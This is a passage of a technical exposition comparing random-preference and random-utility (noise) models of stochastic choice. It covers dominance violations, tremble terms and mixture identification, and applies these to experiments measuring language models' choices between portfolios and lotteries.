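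The account rules out some choice probabilities only because it bans negative weights. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, note that if weights could be negative, mixtures would fit any choice probabilities over a finite set of options. Human choices often fit even without negative weights. McCausland and Marley report that in earlier tests, all but a few individuals were consistent with the full Block–Marschak conditions.

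Choices from larger menus can also show that the variation comes from a mixture of rankings rather than independent noise. McCausland and Marley describe a researcher who is equally likely to want a graduate student or a research assistant, and who ranks three candidates x, y, z as students and z, y, x as assistants. The researcher picks y half the time when the only alternative is x or z, but never when all three are available.

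Independent noise can't produce this result. If y beats x, y's error was probably favorable, which makes y more likely to beat z as well. So the probability of choosing y from the full menu must be at least the product of its two pairwise probabilities, which is one quarter. This is the multiplicative inequality, and it holds for independent errors of any size or shape, including the dice. A violation doesn't refute every noise model, because errors that raise x's utility whenever they lower z's can also push y's probability below this bound.

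The ordinary logit is easier to refute, because it keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities the same in every menu. Yang and Brandenburger show that every choice rule with this property is a mixture, but some mixtures lack it. In the mixture of xyz, zxy and yzx, the ratio of x to y is 7 to 3 when they are the only options but 4 to 3 when z is also available.

### Many mixtures can fit the same choices

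Even when a mixture of orderings fits the data, other mixtures may fit equally well. Suppose a chooser offered any two of x, y and z picks each half the time. The chooser might draw xyz and zyx with equal probability, or all six orderings with equal probability. Choices from the full menu would distinguish these cases, because the chooser would never take y with the two-ordering mixture but would take it a third of the time with all six. Turansick credits Block and Marschak with showing that the mixture is always unique for up to three options if the researcher observes every menu.

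With four options, even choices from every menu may not identify the mixture of orderings. Turansick discusses an example by Peter Fishburn, restated here with coffee, tea, cake and toast. In one mixture, half the draws rank them coffee, tea, cake, toast, and the other half rank them tea, coffee, toast, cake. In another mixture, half rank them coffee, tea, toast, cake, and the other half rank them tea, coffee, cake, toast. The two mixtures have no ordering in common, but in both, every draw ranks the drinks above the food, half the draws favor each drink, and half favor each food. The mixtures differ only in whether the draws that favor coffee also favor cake, and no single choice from any menu reveals that.

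Different mixtures of preference orderings can fit the same choices equally well. Two choices made under the same draw of an ordering would help tell the mixtures apart, but a researcher who starts a fresh conversation for every question never sees such a pair. The problem affects any language model whose choices follow a logit over four or more options. Turansick points out that a logit gives some weight to every ordering, so another mixture will always fit equally well. Turansick's later paper, *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), shows that as the number of options grows, a uniquely determined mixture can use only a share of the possible orderings that shrinks toward zero. A list of orderings fitted to a language model's choices may therefore be one of many that fit equally well.

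### Why the options need known structure

Choice rates can identify a unique distribution of utilities when the options are lotteries. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, so that only u($50) varies from draw to draw. The choice is between $50 for certain and a lottery that pays $100 with probability t and otherwise nothing. An expected-utility chooser takes the lottery when t is greater than u($50). The rate of choosing the lottery is therefore the share of draws in which u($50) is below t, and raising t from 0 to 1 reveals the whole distribution of u($50).

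Gul and Pesendorfer proved that, for any finite number of prizes, only one distribution over expected-utility orderings can produce a given set of choice probabilities. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that this result still holds if choosers also vary in how much they dislike disappointment, but fails for the wider class of preferences that satisfy betweenness, the rule that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Under weighted expected utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. The researcher therefore has to specify which theory the preferences follow, as well as the options.

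Noise could still explain the choices even if the mixture is unique, because a suitable error could produce the same rates as t rises. But once the researcher has recovered the distribution of u($50), that distribution fixes the choice probabilities for every other pair of lotteries over the same prizes, with no free parameters left.

The core theory also rules out some orderings, so independent noise is no longer a special case of random preference. For example, $30, $40 and $50 can be ranked in six ways, but only one ranking always puts more money above less. Independent Gumbel or normal errors give all six rankings some probability, while a random-preference model in which more money is always better gives that one ranking a probability of 1.

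## How often should a plainly worse option be chosen under each account?

The random-preference model predicts that a chooser will never pick a plainly worse option, while a noise model with errors of a fixed size predicts that this will happen often when the two options are close in value. In two large experiments, people picked the worse option about 1.5% of the time, which fits neither prediction. Economists have revised both accounts to match this result.

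### What makes a lottery plainly worse

Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose a 20% chance of £30 over a 15% chance of £30, whatever their attitude to risk, if both lotteries pay nothing otherwise. Economists say that the 20% lottery first-order stochastically dominates the 15% one. In general, lottery A dominates lottery B if A gives at least as high a chance as B of winning x or more for every amount x, and a higher chance for at least one amount. Neither a sure £10 nor a 50% chance of £30 dominates the other, because the sure payment is more likely to bring at least £10 and the gamble is more likely to bring £30.

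Every increasing utility function agrees about dominance. Let the prizes be x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, and let G_A(x) be the chance that A pays x or more. The difference in expected utility is then

V(A) − V(B) = Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × [G_A(xᵢ) − G_B(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The first bracket is positive whenever more money is better. If A dominates B, the second bracket is never negative and is positive at least once, so A comes out ahead.

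The same argument applies to rank-dependent theory, a popular extension of expected utility in which people distort probabilities. The theory replaces each G with w(G), where w is an increasing function, so a 20% chance of £30 still beats a 15% chance of £30. A chooser can therefore exaggerate small probabilities and still respect dominance.

### Zero against 27%

In the random-preference model, if every ordering in the collection respects dominance, every draw ranks A above B and the chance of choosing B is zero. This holds however much the orderings differ in how they treat risk, and however small A's advantage is. Loomes and colleagues give the example of a coin flip for €20 or nothing against a coin flip for €20 or five cents. The second lottery ranks higher in every draw because of the extra five cents.

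In the noise model, the error rate depends on the gap in value. Suppose the utilities of £0, £10 and £30 are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the errors are logistic, so that

p(A,B) = 1/(1 + exp(−20 × (V(A) − V(B)))).

The factor of 20 sets how precise the chooser is. A 20% chance of £30 has a utility of 0.20 and a 15% chance has a utility of 0.15, so the gap is 0.05 and the chooser takes the worse lottery 27% of the time. For the five-cent coin flip, the gap is so small that the chooser would take the worse option close to half the time.

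In the second pair, neither option dominates. The first is a 90% chance of £30, and the second is a 70% chance of £30 with a 30% chance of £10. Their expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88. The gap is 0.02, and the chooser picks the first option 60% of the time. The noise model treats this pair like the pair with dominance because its choice probabilities depend only on the size of the gap.

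Random preference produces the same 60/40 split if 60% of draws rank the 90% chance of £30 higher. With u(£0) = 0 and u(£30) = 1, a draw does this when 0.2 is more than 0.3 × u(£10), so u(£10) must be below two thirds. The chance of choosing the dominated lottery is still zero.

Rare violations don't refute fixed noise on their own, because the chooser might be precise. Raising the factor from 20 to 85 would lower the error rate on the dominance pair to 1.4%. But it would also turn the 60/40 split into 85/15, and choices with a gap of 0.05 would be almost perfectly consistent, with or without dominance. It would therefore count against fixed noise if people were much more consistent when one option dominates than when the values are about as far apart but neither option dominates.

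### The 1998 experiment

Loomes and Sugden (1998) made this comparison in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*. They gave 92 people 45 choices between two lotteries, and presented each choice twice. In five of the pairs, one lottery dominated the other, usually because its chance of the best prize was five percentage points higher and its chance of the worst prize was five points lower.

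On the 40 pairs without dominance, people changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%. On the five dominance pairs, they chose the worse lottery 13 times in 920, or 1.4%.

The first of these percentages counts pairs of answers that disagree, and the second counts single answers. Someone who picks one option 90% of the time will change their answer on 18% of repeats, so a reversal rate of 18.4% means that, on average, people made their less frequent choice at least 10% of the time. At that rate, the experiment would have produced more than 90 dominance violations instead of 13.

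Loomes and colleagues add that the expected values were mostly closer together in the dominance pairs, so fixed noise should, if anything, have produced more errors there. Harless and Camerer's constant error rate also fails, because a single rate can't be both 10% and 1.4%. The random-preference model fails too, because it gives even one violation a probability of zero, and there were 13.

### A tremble for random preference

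Adding a tremble fixes this. Half of all trembles result in choosing the worse lottery, so a violation rate of 1.4% implies a tremble rate of about 2.8%.

Adding a tremble doesn't help the fixed-noise account, which already predicts too many violations. In the worked example, it would raise the predicted error rate on the dominance pair from 27% to 27.5%.

In the 2002 analysis of the same data, random preference with a tremble did best with rank-dependent theory as its core. Researchers who estimate random-preference models have little choice but to include a tremble, because without one a single dominated choice makes the whole data set impossible under the model. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, added a tremble for this reason, and added one to the noise model too to keep the comparison fair.

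In *Stronger Utility*, Blavatskyy (2011) objects that the tremble is an artificial extra parameter. But in *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox (2007) cites work by Peter Moffatt and Simon Peters that found significant evidence of trembles even in experiments where no option dominated another.

### Noise that shrinks when the choice is easy

The noise model needs a different change, so that its errors almost disappear when one option dominates but stay large when each option has some advantage.

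The simplest way is to add a step before the valuation. Loomes and colleagues mention the editing phase of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In this phase, people discard any obviously dominated option, so noise affects only the choice among the options that remain. This works, but it adds a special rule for dominance without explaining why dominated options should be exempt from the noise.

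Blavatskyy builds dominance into the noise. In the pair without dominance, the 90% chance of £30 pays £30 instead of £10 in 20% of cases, an advantage worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The other option pays £10 instead of nothing in 10% of cases, an advantage worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The net gap is still 0.02, but the two advantages add up to 0.14.

If a and b are the advantages of A and B, *Stronger Utility* sets

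p(A,B) = F((a − b)/(a + b)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the error. In this pair the ratio is 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14. When A dominates B, b is zero and the ratio is 1, however small A's advantage is. If the errors never exceed 1, the chooser never violates dominance. If they occasionally do, violations are rare. With a logistic error scaled to keep the 60/40 split, the violation rate in the worked example falls from 27% to about 6%.

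Blavatskyy's other model, from *A Model of Probabilistic Choice Satisfying First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2011), rules out violations. As Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) describe it in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, the model compares each lottery with the best lottery that both of them dominate. The chance of choosing A depends on A's lead over that benchmark relative to B's lead. In the simplest version, p(A,B) = a/(a + b), where a and b are the leads of A and B. This gives 0.08/0.14, or 57%, for the pair without dominance. A dominated lottery has no lead, so its probability of being chosen is zero. The model therefore needs a tremble for the same reason that random preference does.

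Wilcox's contextual utility instead divides the value gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. The idea comes from perception experiments, in which listeners confuse the same tones more often when the whole set of tones covers a wider range. Wilcox mainly wanted to make a more risk-averse person always more likely to choose the safer of two lotteries with the same average payoff, which fixed noise doesn't guarantee, rather than to fix dominance. Keffert and Schweizer suggest that this kind of criticism of noise models is valid but may be too strict.

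For sure payments, contextual utility respects dominance almost perfectly. The utility gap between £10 and £9 is also the whole range, so the ratio is 1, and with a factor of 20 the error rate is about two in a billion. But contextual utility doesn't reduce the error rate when the choice is between a 20% and a 15% chance of £30. The utility difference between £0 and £30 is 1, so dividing by it leaves the error rate at 27%. Wilcox therefore applies the formula only to pairs without dominance and uses a tremble for pairs with it.

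### Which repair fits people better?

*Stronger Utility* tests several noise models on data that John Hey published in 2001, from 53 people who each answered 100 questions five times. They chose a dominated lottery 24 times in 1,590 opportunities, or 1.5%, which is very close to the 1998 figure. With expected utility as the core theory, Blavatskyy's noise fitted significantly better than fixed noise for 22 of the 53 people and significantly better than contextual utility for ten. It did not fit significantly worse than either model for anyone. The comparison did not include random preference, so it shows only that the repair improves the noise model.

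In *Comment on “A model of probabilistic choice satisfying first-order stochastic dominance”* (2014), Loomes, Rodríguez-Puerta and Pinto-Prades dispute the claim that Blavatskyy's other 2011 model fits experimental data better than existing models. They cite existing evidence that gives reason for caution and question whether the comparisons with rival models were adequate.

Wilcox found that contextual utility explained the choices in Hey and Orme's 1994 experiment better than random preference did, and that its advantage was especially large when predicting new choices. That experiment had no dominance pairs, so random preference's strongest prediction couldn't give it an advantage. Which account does better seems to depend quite heavily on which questions the researcher asks.

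### What is still testable after both repairs

Tests of dominance can still rule out fixed noise. With a factor of 20, fixed noise predicts that people will choose the worse lottery 45% of the time if the chances of winning £30 differ by one percentage point, 27% if they differ by five, and 2% if they differ by 20. Random preference with a tremble predicts the same rate for all three differences. A language model can answer each question thousands of times, which is enough to measure a rate near 1% and see whether it changes with the size of the difference.

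But Blavatskyy's noise also predicts a constant violation rate, because the ratio is 1 in every dominance pair. A low, flat rate therefore can't distinguish it from random preference with a tremble. If the rate rises steadily as the gap shrinks, that is evidence against both repairs.

Both are also in trouble if people choose a dominated option most of the time, and this does happen when the dominance is hard to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered a choice between these two gambles:

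| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $91 | 92% chance of $99 |
| Second | 2% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $8 | 95% chance of $99 |

The second gamble dominates the first because it has a better chance of paying more than $6, the same chance of paying at least $91, and a better chance of paying $99. Most people chose the first, perhaps because two of its three prizes are large. Symmetric noise can't raise the worse option's share of choices above 50%, and a 2.8% tremble can't raise it above 1.4%. People may instead have misread the gambles, or their preferences may follow a core theory that doesn't respect dominance. A researcher who wants to test the source of randomness should therefore use pairs in which the dominance is obvious.

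Choices in which neither option dominates the other can separate more of the models. Butler and colleagues tested the assumption that each lottery has its own independent error. They used a risky bet with a 25% chance of £40 and a safer bet on £10, which had a 65% chance of winning for half of the 138 participants and a 90% chance for the other half. Each participant compared both bets with sure payments of £4 to £10 and with bets that gave a 10% to 25% chance of £60. If the value of the risky bet is noisier than that of the safer bet, choices involving the risky bet should respond more gradually to improvements in the alternative, whether that is a sure payment or a chance of £60.

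The risky bet looked noisier against sure payments, and the safer bet looked noisier against the long shots. Of the 138 participants, 101 shifted in this direction and 19 in the opposite one. Each person answered each question only three times, so the individual patterns are rough, but independent noise does not explain such a lopsided split.

Random preference explains the switch without an error term. Suppose a chooser's utility is xʳ, with r varying between 0.5 and 1.5 from draw to draw. The sure payment exactly as good as the risky bet then ranges from £2.50 to about £16, while for the 65% chance of £10 it ranges only from about £4 to £7.50. The order reverses when the bets are measured in chances of winning £60, with the risky bet worth between 14% and 20% and the safer bet between 4% and 27%. A bet looks noisy when the alternative is very different from it, because its value relative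 to that alternative then varies most across draws.

Contextual utility can explain only half of this pattern. When the bets are compared with sure payments, the range of prizes is wider for the risky bet, which makes it look noisier. When they are compared with the long shots, the range is £0 to £60 for both bets, so the safer one shouldn't look noisier. Blavatskyy's model with the common benchmark reproduces both halves because the benchmark changes with the pair. The experiment therefore rules out independent noise, but not random preference or Blavatskyy's model.

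The two remaining accounts differ on whether majority cycles can occur. Both of Blavatskyy's models require weak stochastic transitivity, which a mixture of orderings can violate. Blavatskyy counts this against random preference, arguing that such cycles rarely appear in data. However, Loomes and colleagues report systematic departures from transitivity in their experiment and say that no account of errors can explain them.

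Researchers can also compare how well each account fits a whole set of choices. Conte and Hey simulated 1,000 data sets from a fixed-noise model and 1,000 from a random-preference model, then fitted both models, each with trembles, to every set. On average, the model that had generated the data fitted clearly better. On the random-preference data, the random-preference model had a log-likelihood (higher means a better fit) of −3,467.5, against −3,562.8 for the fixed-noise model. On the fixed-noise data, the fixed-noise model had −3,491.8, against −3,571.3 for the random-preference model. The simulations used noise of a fixed size and assumed that the researcher already knew the form of the utility function, so they don't show that random preference would be as easy to distinguish from Blavatskyy's noise.

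## How do language models treat plainly worse options?

In a 2026 experiment, twelve language models all gave the better of two portfolios the higher probability whenever one was plainly worse. This result fits both accounts because it doesn't show how often a model would choose the worse portfolio. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the same models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other shifted, which neither account allows in its simple form.

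### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked each model to choose between two options for its annual financial portfolio, replying with only A or B. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the actual return may vary. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token was its choice and it had no chance to reason first.

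Seven of the models were open-weight versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral, so the researchers could read their logits directly. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For most of the closed models, the researchers estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

The portfolios had returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, which gave 170 combinations. In the 680 prompts that tested dominance, one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk.

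Each pair was shown in both orders to remove position bias. Suppose label A's logit leads label B's by 1.5 when A is the better portfolio, and trails by 0.5 when the portfolios swap places. Half the difference between 1.5 and −0.5 is 1.0, which is the lead due to the portfolios themselves. The remaining 0.5 of the original lead is bias toward label A.

This correction mattered a lot. The researchers also offered the models two identical portfolios and computed a reflexivity index, which is 1 if a model chooses each label equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. A score of 0.01 means the model chose one label 99.5% of the time.

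Position had less influence when the portfolios differed. The seven open models favored the same label in both orders in 42% of pairs with about equal estimated utility, in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in none of the 1,260 pairs with a dominated portfolio.

### Why a perfect score doesn't separate the accounts

All twelve language models scored 1.000 on monotonicity. For each dominance pair, this index is 1 if the model is more likely to choose the better portfolio and 0 otherwise, so a 51/49 split scores the same as 100/0. Random preference predicts a perfect score. The noise model does too, however large the noise is, provided the errors are symmetric and the language model values the better portfolio more.

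The accounts differ on how often a model picks the worse portfolio. Buchanan and Foster did not set out to compare them, but their estimates make it possible to work out what the noise model predicts. They valued each portfolio as

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the average squared return (σ² + μ², with σ the standard deviation), and β measures risk aversion. They assumed that the logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in V, so a model with a high κ has little noise.

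Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average and the other 8%, both with a standard deviation of 20%. R is 500 for the first and 464 for the second, so the difference in V is 2 − 36β. For Llama 3.1 8B, κ is 0.039 and β is 0.0091, which gives a logit gap of 0.064. The noise model predicts that Llama will choose the worse portfolio 48% of the time. For Gemma 4, κ is 1.48 and β is 0.0045, so the logit gap is 2.7 and the predicted rate is 6%. The predicted rates for the other five open models are between 23% and 46%.

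Random preference predicts that a model will almost never choose the plainly worse option. If the two return distributions have the same shape, the first portfolio is the second with two percentage points added to every outcome. Every preference ordering that ranks more money above less therefore ranks the first portfolio higher, so only a tremble can produce the worse choice.

In the experiment's dominance pairs, the worse portfolio also carried more risk, which widens the gap. If the 8% portfolio had a standard deviation of 25%, random utility would predict error rates of 46% for Llama and 1.5% for Gemma 4. Random preference still predicts almost no errors, but only if no ordering in the collection ranks a portfolio higher simply for being riskier.

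These predictions are a real test because Buchanan and Foster left dominance pairs out of the data they used to estimate κ and β. A low κ means the choice probability changed only gradually as the tradeoff between return and risk changed. Either noise or a wide spread of risk attitudes could cause this, but only noise would also cause errors on dominance pairs.

The published results give only a rough idea of the actual error rates. In one set of dominance pairs, the log-odds of choosing the better portfolio (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) averaged 6.1 across the seven open models. That corresponds to an error rate of 0.2%, which would be consistent with random preference with a small tremble. But the models with the largest κ may account for most of that average. If the fitted noise model is right, Gemma 4's log-odds averaged more than 20 on these pairs, while Llama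 3.1 8B's averaged between 0.55 and 1.08, depending on whether the pairs differed more in return or in risk. At those values, Llama would choose the worse portfolio 25% to 36% of the time.

Llama favored the better portfolio in both orders on all 180 of its pairs, so the portfolios always affected the logits more than position did. However, its position premium averaged only about 0.17, and a lead just above that would still mean an error rate of nearly 46%. The researchers recorded the logits for these prompts, so they could calculate the true error rates without a new experiment.

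The perfect scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are slightly more informative, because they come from about 20 samples per prompt. If a model chose the worse portfolio a third of the time, that portfolio would win or tie in about 9% of sets of 20 samples, so a perfect score over hundreds of pairs would be very unlikely. These models probably err less often than that on most pairs, but 20 samples are too few to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one on any single pair.

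### When a more cautious chooser takes more risks

The noise model can make a more risk-averse chooser look less cautious. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that, with noise of a fixed size, this happens for the utility functions economists use most.

A chooser with utility u(x) = xʳ and logistic noise with a scale of 1 can take either $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. If r = 0.5, the utility gap in favor of the $40 is 1.32, and the chooser takes the gamble 21% of the time. If r = 0.1, the chooser is so cautious that the gamble is worth only about ten cents to them, yet they take it 34% of the time. The lower r brings the utilities closer together, which shrinks the gap to 1.45 − 0.79 ≈ 0.65, so the same noise reverses the choice more often.

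Changing the noise doesn't solve the problem. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives an example in which Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and also less noisy. When the choice is between a sure $10 and a coin flip between $4 and $16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob takes it 62% of the time. When all the amounts triple, the same model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob, so Bob now takes the sure amount more often even though Anne is more risk-averse. The paper proves that, for the standard utility functions, some reversals remain whatever the shape of each person's noise.

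Random preference avoids these reversals when one lottery is a riskier version of the other with the same average. Every risk-averse ordering then ranks the safer lottery higher, so the account predicts that both people always choose it. As with dominated options, this prediction is too strict without a tremble.

Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a utility that is linear in β. The utility gap between two portfolios is Δμ − βΔR, so if the riskier portfolio has a higher R, raising β always makes it less attractive. At a given κ, a more risk-averse model then chooses it less often.

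But κ differs almost fortyfold between the models. Llama 3.1 8B is twice as risk-averse as Gemma 4 by the estimates of β, and both should prefer a portfolio with an 8% return and 20% risk to one with a 10% return and 30% risk. Yet the fitted models predict that Llama will take the riskier portfolio 47% of the time and Gemma only 36%. A researcher has to compare the values of β, not just the choices, to learn which model is more cautious.

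Quadratic utility also has a drawback for tests of dominance, because it doesn't always assign higher utility to a higher return. Utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then falls. For Ministral, the most risk-averse model, the peak is at 44%, so the formula, taken literally, implies that Ministral would prefer a 44% return to a 60% return. The formula can still describe how a model trades off average return against risk.

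### A third option that should never win

Buchanan and Foster also asked each model to choose from three portfolios, the third of which had a lower expected return and more risk than either of the others. A classic decoy, like the third camera in the earlier example, is worse than only one of the original two options, as *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) explains. The third portfolio was worse than both, so there was no obvious reason why adding it would make either of them more attractive than the other.

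Under random preference, adding the third portfolio should not change the probabilities of choosing the other two if no ordering ranks it first. Under logit noise with stable values, the third portfolio may take some choices from the other two, but the ratio between their probabilities should stay the same. A change in that ratio would therefore count against both accounts.

How strongly a shift between the original two options counts as evidence depends on how often the third option is chosen. Under regularity, adding a third option can't increase the share of either original option, so neither can lose more than the third option's share. If that share is 1%, a 50/50 split can become 50/49, but not 60/39. A large shift would therefore violate regularity if the third option was rarely chosen.

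The researchers measured the change with an index for independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two options, the index is

2/(1 + exp(|D|)),

which is 1 when the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. No model scored 1. Among the open models, the scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the closed models fell between these two.

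The table converts each open model's average score back into a shift in log-odds. Dividing the shift by κ gives the change in expected return that would have the same effect. The conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over many menus.

| Model | Index | Shift in log-odds | Equivalent change in return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
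| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest shift relative to how much it responds to returns. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score mainly because it responds so weakly to everything. The index therefore partly measures how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk aversion but different values of κ. The index fell from 0.95 at κ = 1 to 0.50 at κ = 4.

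Regularity, though, depends on the shift in probability. If Gemma 4 is evenly split between two portfolios, a shift of 2.7 gives one of them 94% of the choices that don't go to the third. Regularity could then hold only if the third portfolio took at least 47% of all choices, which is unlikely for a dominated option and a model as precise as Gemma 4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 54%, so the third portfolio would need only about 7%, which a model that noisy could easily give it. So Gemma 4 probably violates regularity on closely matched pairs, while Llama may violate only the stricter rule that the odds stay constant.

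When one portfolio is already a strong favorite, even a large shift in log-odds changes few choices. A shift of 2.7 can lower the chance of choosing it from 99.9% only to about 98.5%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences varies, and that this variation affects choices only when the models are nearly indifferent between portfolios.

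### Is the prompt to blame?

Adding an option also changes the prompt, which now has an extra line, a third label and different text around the original options. Perhaps the model's preferences are stable and only its response to the layout changes.

Position bias is only weakly linked to how much the odds shift when the third option is added. Buchanan and Foster suggest that it makes the odds fragile, because some of the models with the worst reflexivity scores also had the largest shifts. Across all twelve models, however, the correlation between the reflexivity and third-option scores is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios fairly evenly, with a reflexivity score of 0.797, but scored 0.327 when the third option was added. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for reflexivity and 0.802 with the third option.

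Position effects also vary between tasks. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models increasingly favored early options as the list grew. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), models choosing among three products were less likely to pick a product when it was listed first. A correction for position that works with two options may therefore fail with three.

A larger experiment, reported in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. The texts were mostly customer requests, and the task was to say what each customer wanted. The researchers compared the odds between the right label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. They tried the third label in every position to control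 for the effect of position.

Even an unrelated news topic, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.2 turns a 50/50 split into 55/45, but regularity allows a change of only a tenth of a percentage point. Position bias can't easily explain this.

Listing all the labels in one prompt can make a model's log-odds less stable. Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two other models. One scored each label separately, without seeing the rest of the list, and its log-odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other, a small Qwen model, read all the labels in one prompt, and its log-odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10. Jev itself became almost perfectly stable when they asked it a yes/no question about each label instead, but it then chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less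 often.

These tasks have right answers, so the probabilities reflect the model's beliefs rather than its preferences. But the mechanism should be the same for portfolios, because when a language model reads the whole menu, each option can affect how it assesses the others.

Attributing failed predictions to the prompt does not save either account, because both need something to stay fixed when the menu changes. If values can change with every menu, the noise model becomes the universal logit, which can fit any positive choice probabilities. Random preference has the same problem if the distribution of orderings can change with every menu. A researcher who wants to keep either account has to specify which changes to the prompt leave preferences the same, and show that they do.

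One test by Rajput and colleagues favors random preference over random utility with independent logit noise. They added a paraphrase of the wrong label to a list where the right label had an average probability of 65.6%. Under independent noise, the paraphrase gets its own share as if it were a new option, so the right label should fall to about 49%. Under random preference, the right label stays at 65.6% if the orderings rank the two versions of the wrong label next to each other. The measured probability was 64.0%. Noise that is correlated between similar options would produce the same result, so the test is evidence only against independent noise.

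### Do reasoning models make the same mistakes?

Direct tests of dominance on reasoning models are scarce. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) but did not test dominance. Models satisfied the four axioms more often when they could reason before answering. With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model switched almost abruptly from a sure payment to a gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher.

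Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar pattern when they gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an ideal chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. The order of the options hardly affected these reasoning models but strongly affected models that answer without long reasoning.

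If a model nearly always takes the higher expected payoff, the two accounts are harder to tell apart. Under random utility, the model's choices have very little noise, while under random preference, almost all of its orderings are close to risk-neutral. Both accounts then predict very few dominated choices, except that random utility with fixed noise still predicts many errors when the better option's advantage is tiny.

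Asking an ordinary model to explain itself has a weaker effect. When Buchanan and Foster did this with four small open models, κ rose in all of them. In the example with returns of 10% and 8%, the predicted rate of choosing the worse portfolio would fall from 48% to 42% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 24% for Qwen 3 8B. But position bias also grew in all four models, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched to favoring the other label.

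Position affects the choices of reasoning models too. In the three-product choices of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 31 to 37 percentage points for GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek R1. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how context affects the choices of 12 models and found that neither larger size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect. Reasoning models may therefore also fail the test with a dominated third option, even if they never choose that option.

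An experiment in the LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* gave eight dominance checks to four newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. With three prompt formats and ten samples of each question, a model would give 240 answers at each setting. If it chose dominated options as rarely as people do, about 1.4% of the time, it would make only three or four errors. The 240 answers are enough to reveal a 10% error rate, but three or four errors are far too few to show whether the rate depends on how much worse the dominated option is.

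## What do choices between two lotteries and their mixture reveal?

If a chooser takes lottery A over lottery B 88% of the time, random preference predicts that it will take A over an even mixture of A and B 88% of the time, while the noise model predicts 73%. A few hundred answers can detect a difference that large, whereas a test of dominance has to measure error rates of around 1%. But the random-preference prediction holds only if the chooser's orderings satisfy betweenness, and people's choices often seem to violate it.

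### Halfway between two lotteries

A mixture lottery gives lottery A with probability α and lottery B otherwise. Let A be the 50% chance of $100 from the first example, and let B be the sure $40. Their even mixture, C, pays $100 with probability 25%, $40 with probability 50%, and nothing with probability 25%.

Under betweenness, C must rank between A and B. Expected utility guarantees this because the value of a mixture is an average:

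V(C) = αV(A) + (1 − α)V(B).

With r = 1, the values of A, C and B are 50, 45 and 40. With r = 0.5, they are about 5, 5.7 and 6.3. A is best for the first type and B is best for the second, but C is in the middle for both.

Under random preference, every draw gives the ordering A, C, B or B, C, A, ignoring ties. The same draws put A above B, A above C and C above B, so p(A,B), p(A,C) and p(C,B) are equal. C never comes first, so the chooser never picks it from a menu of all three.

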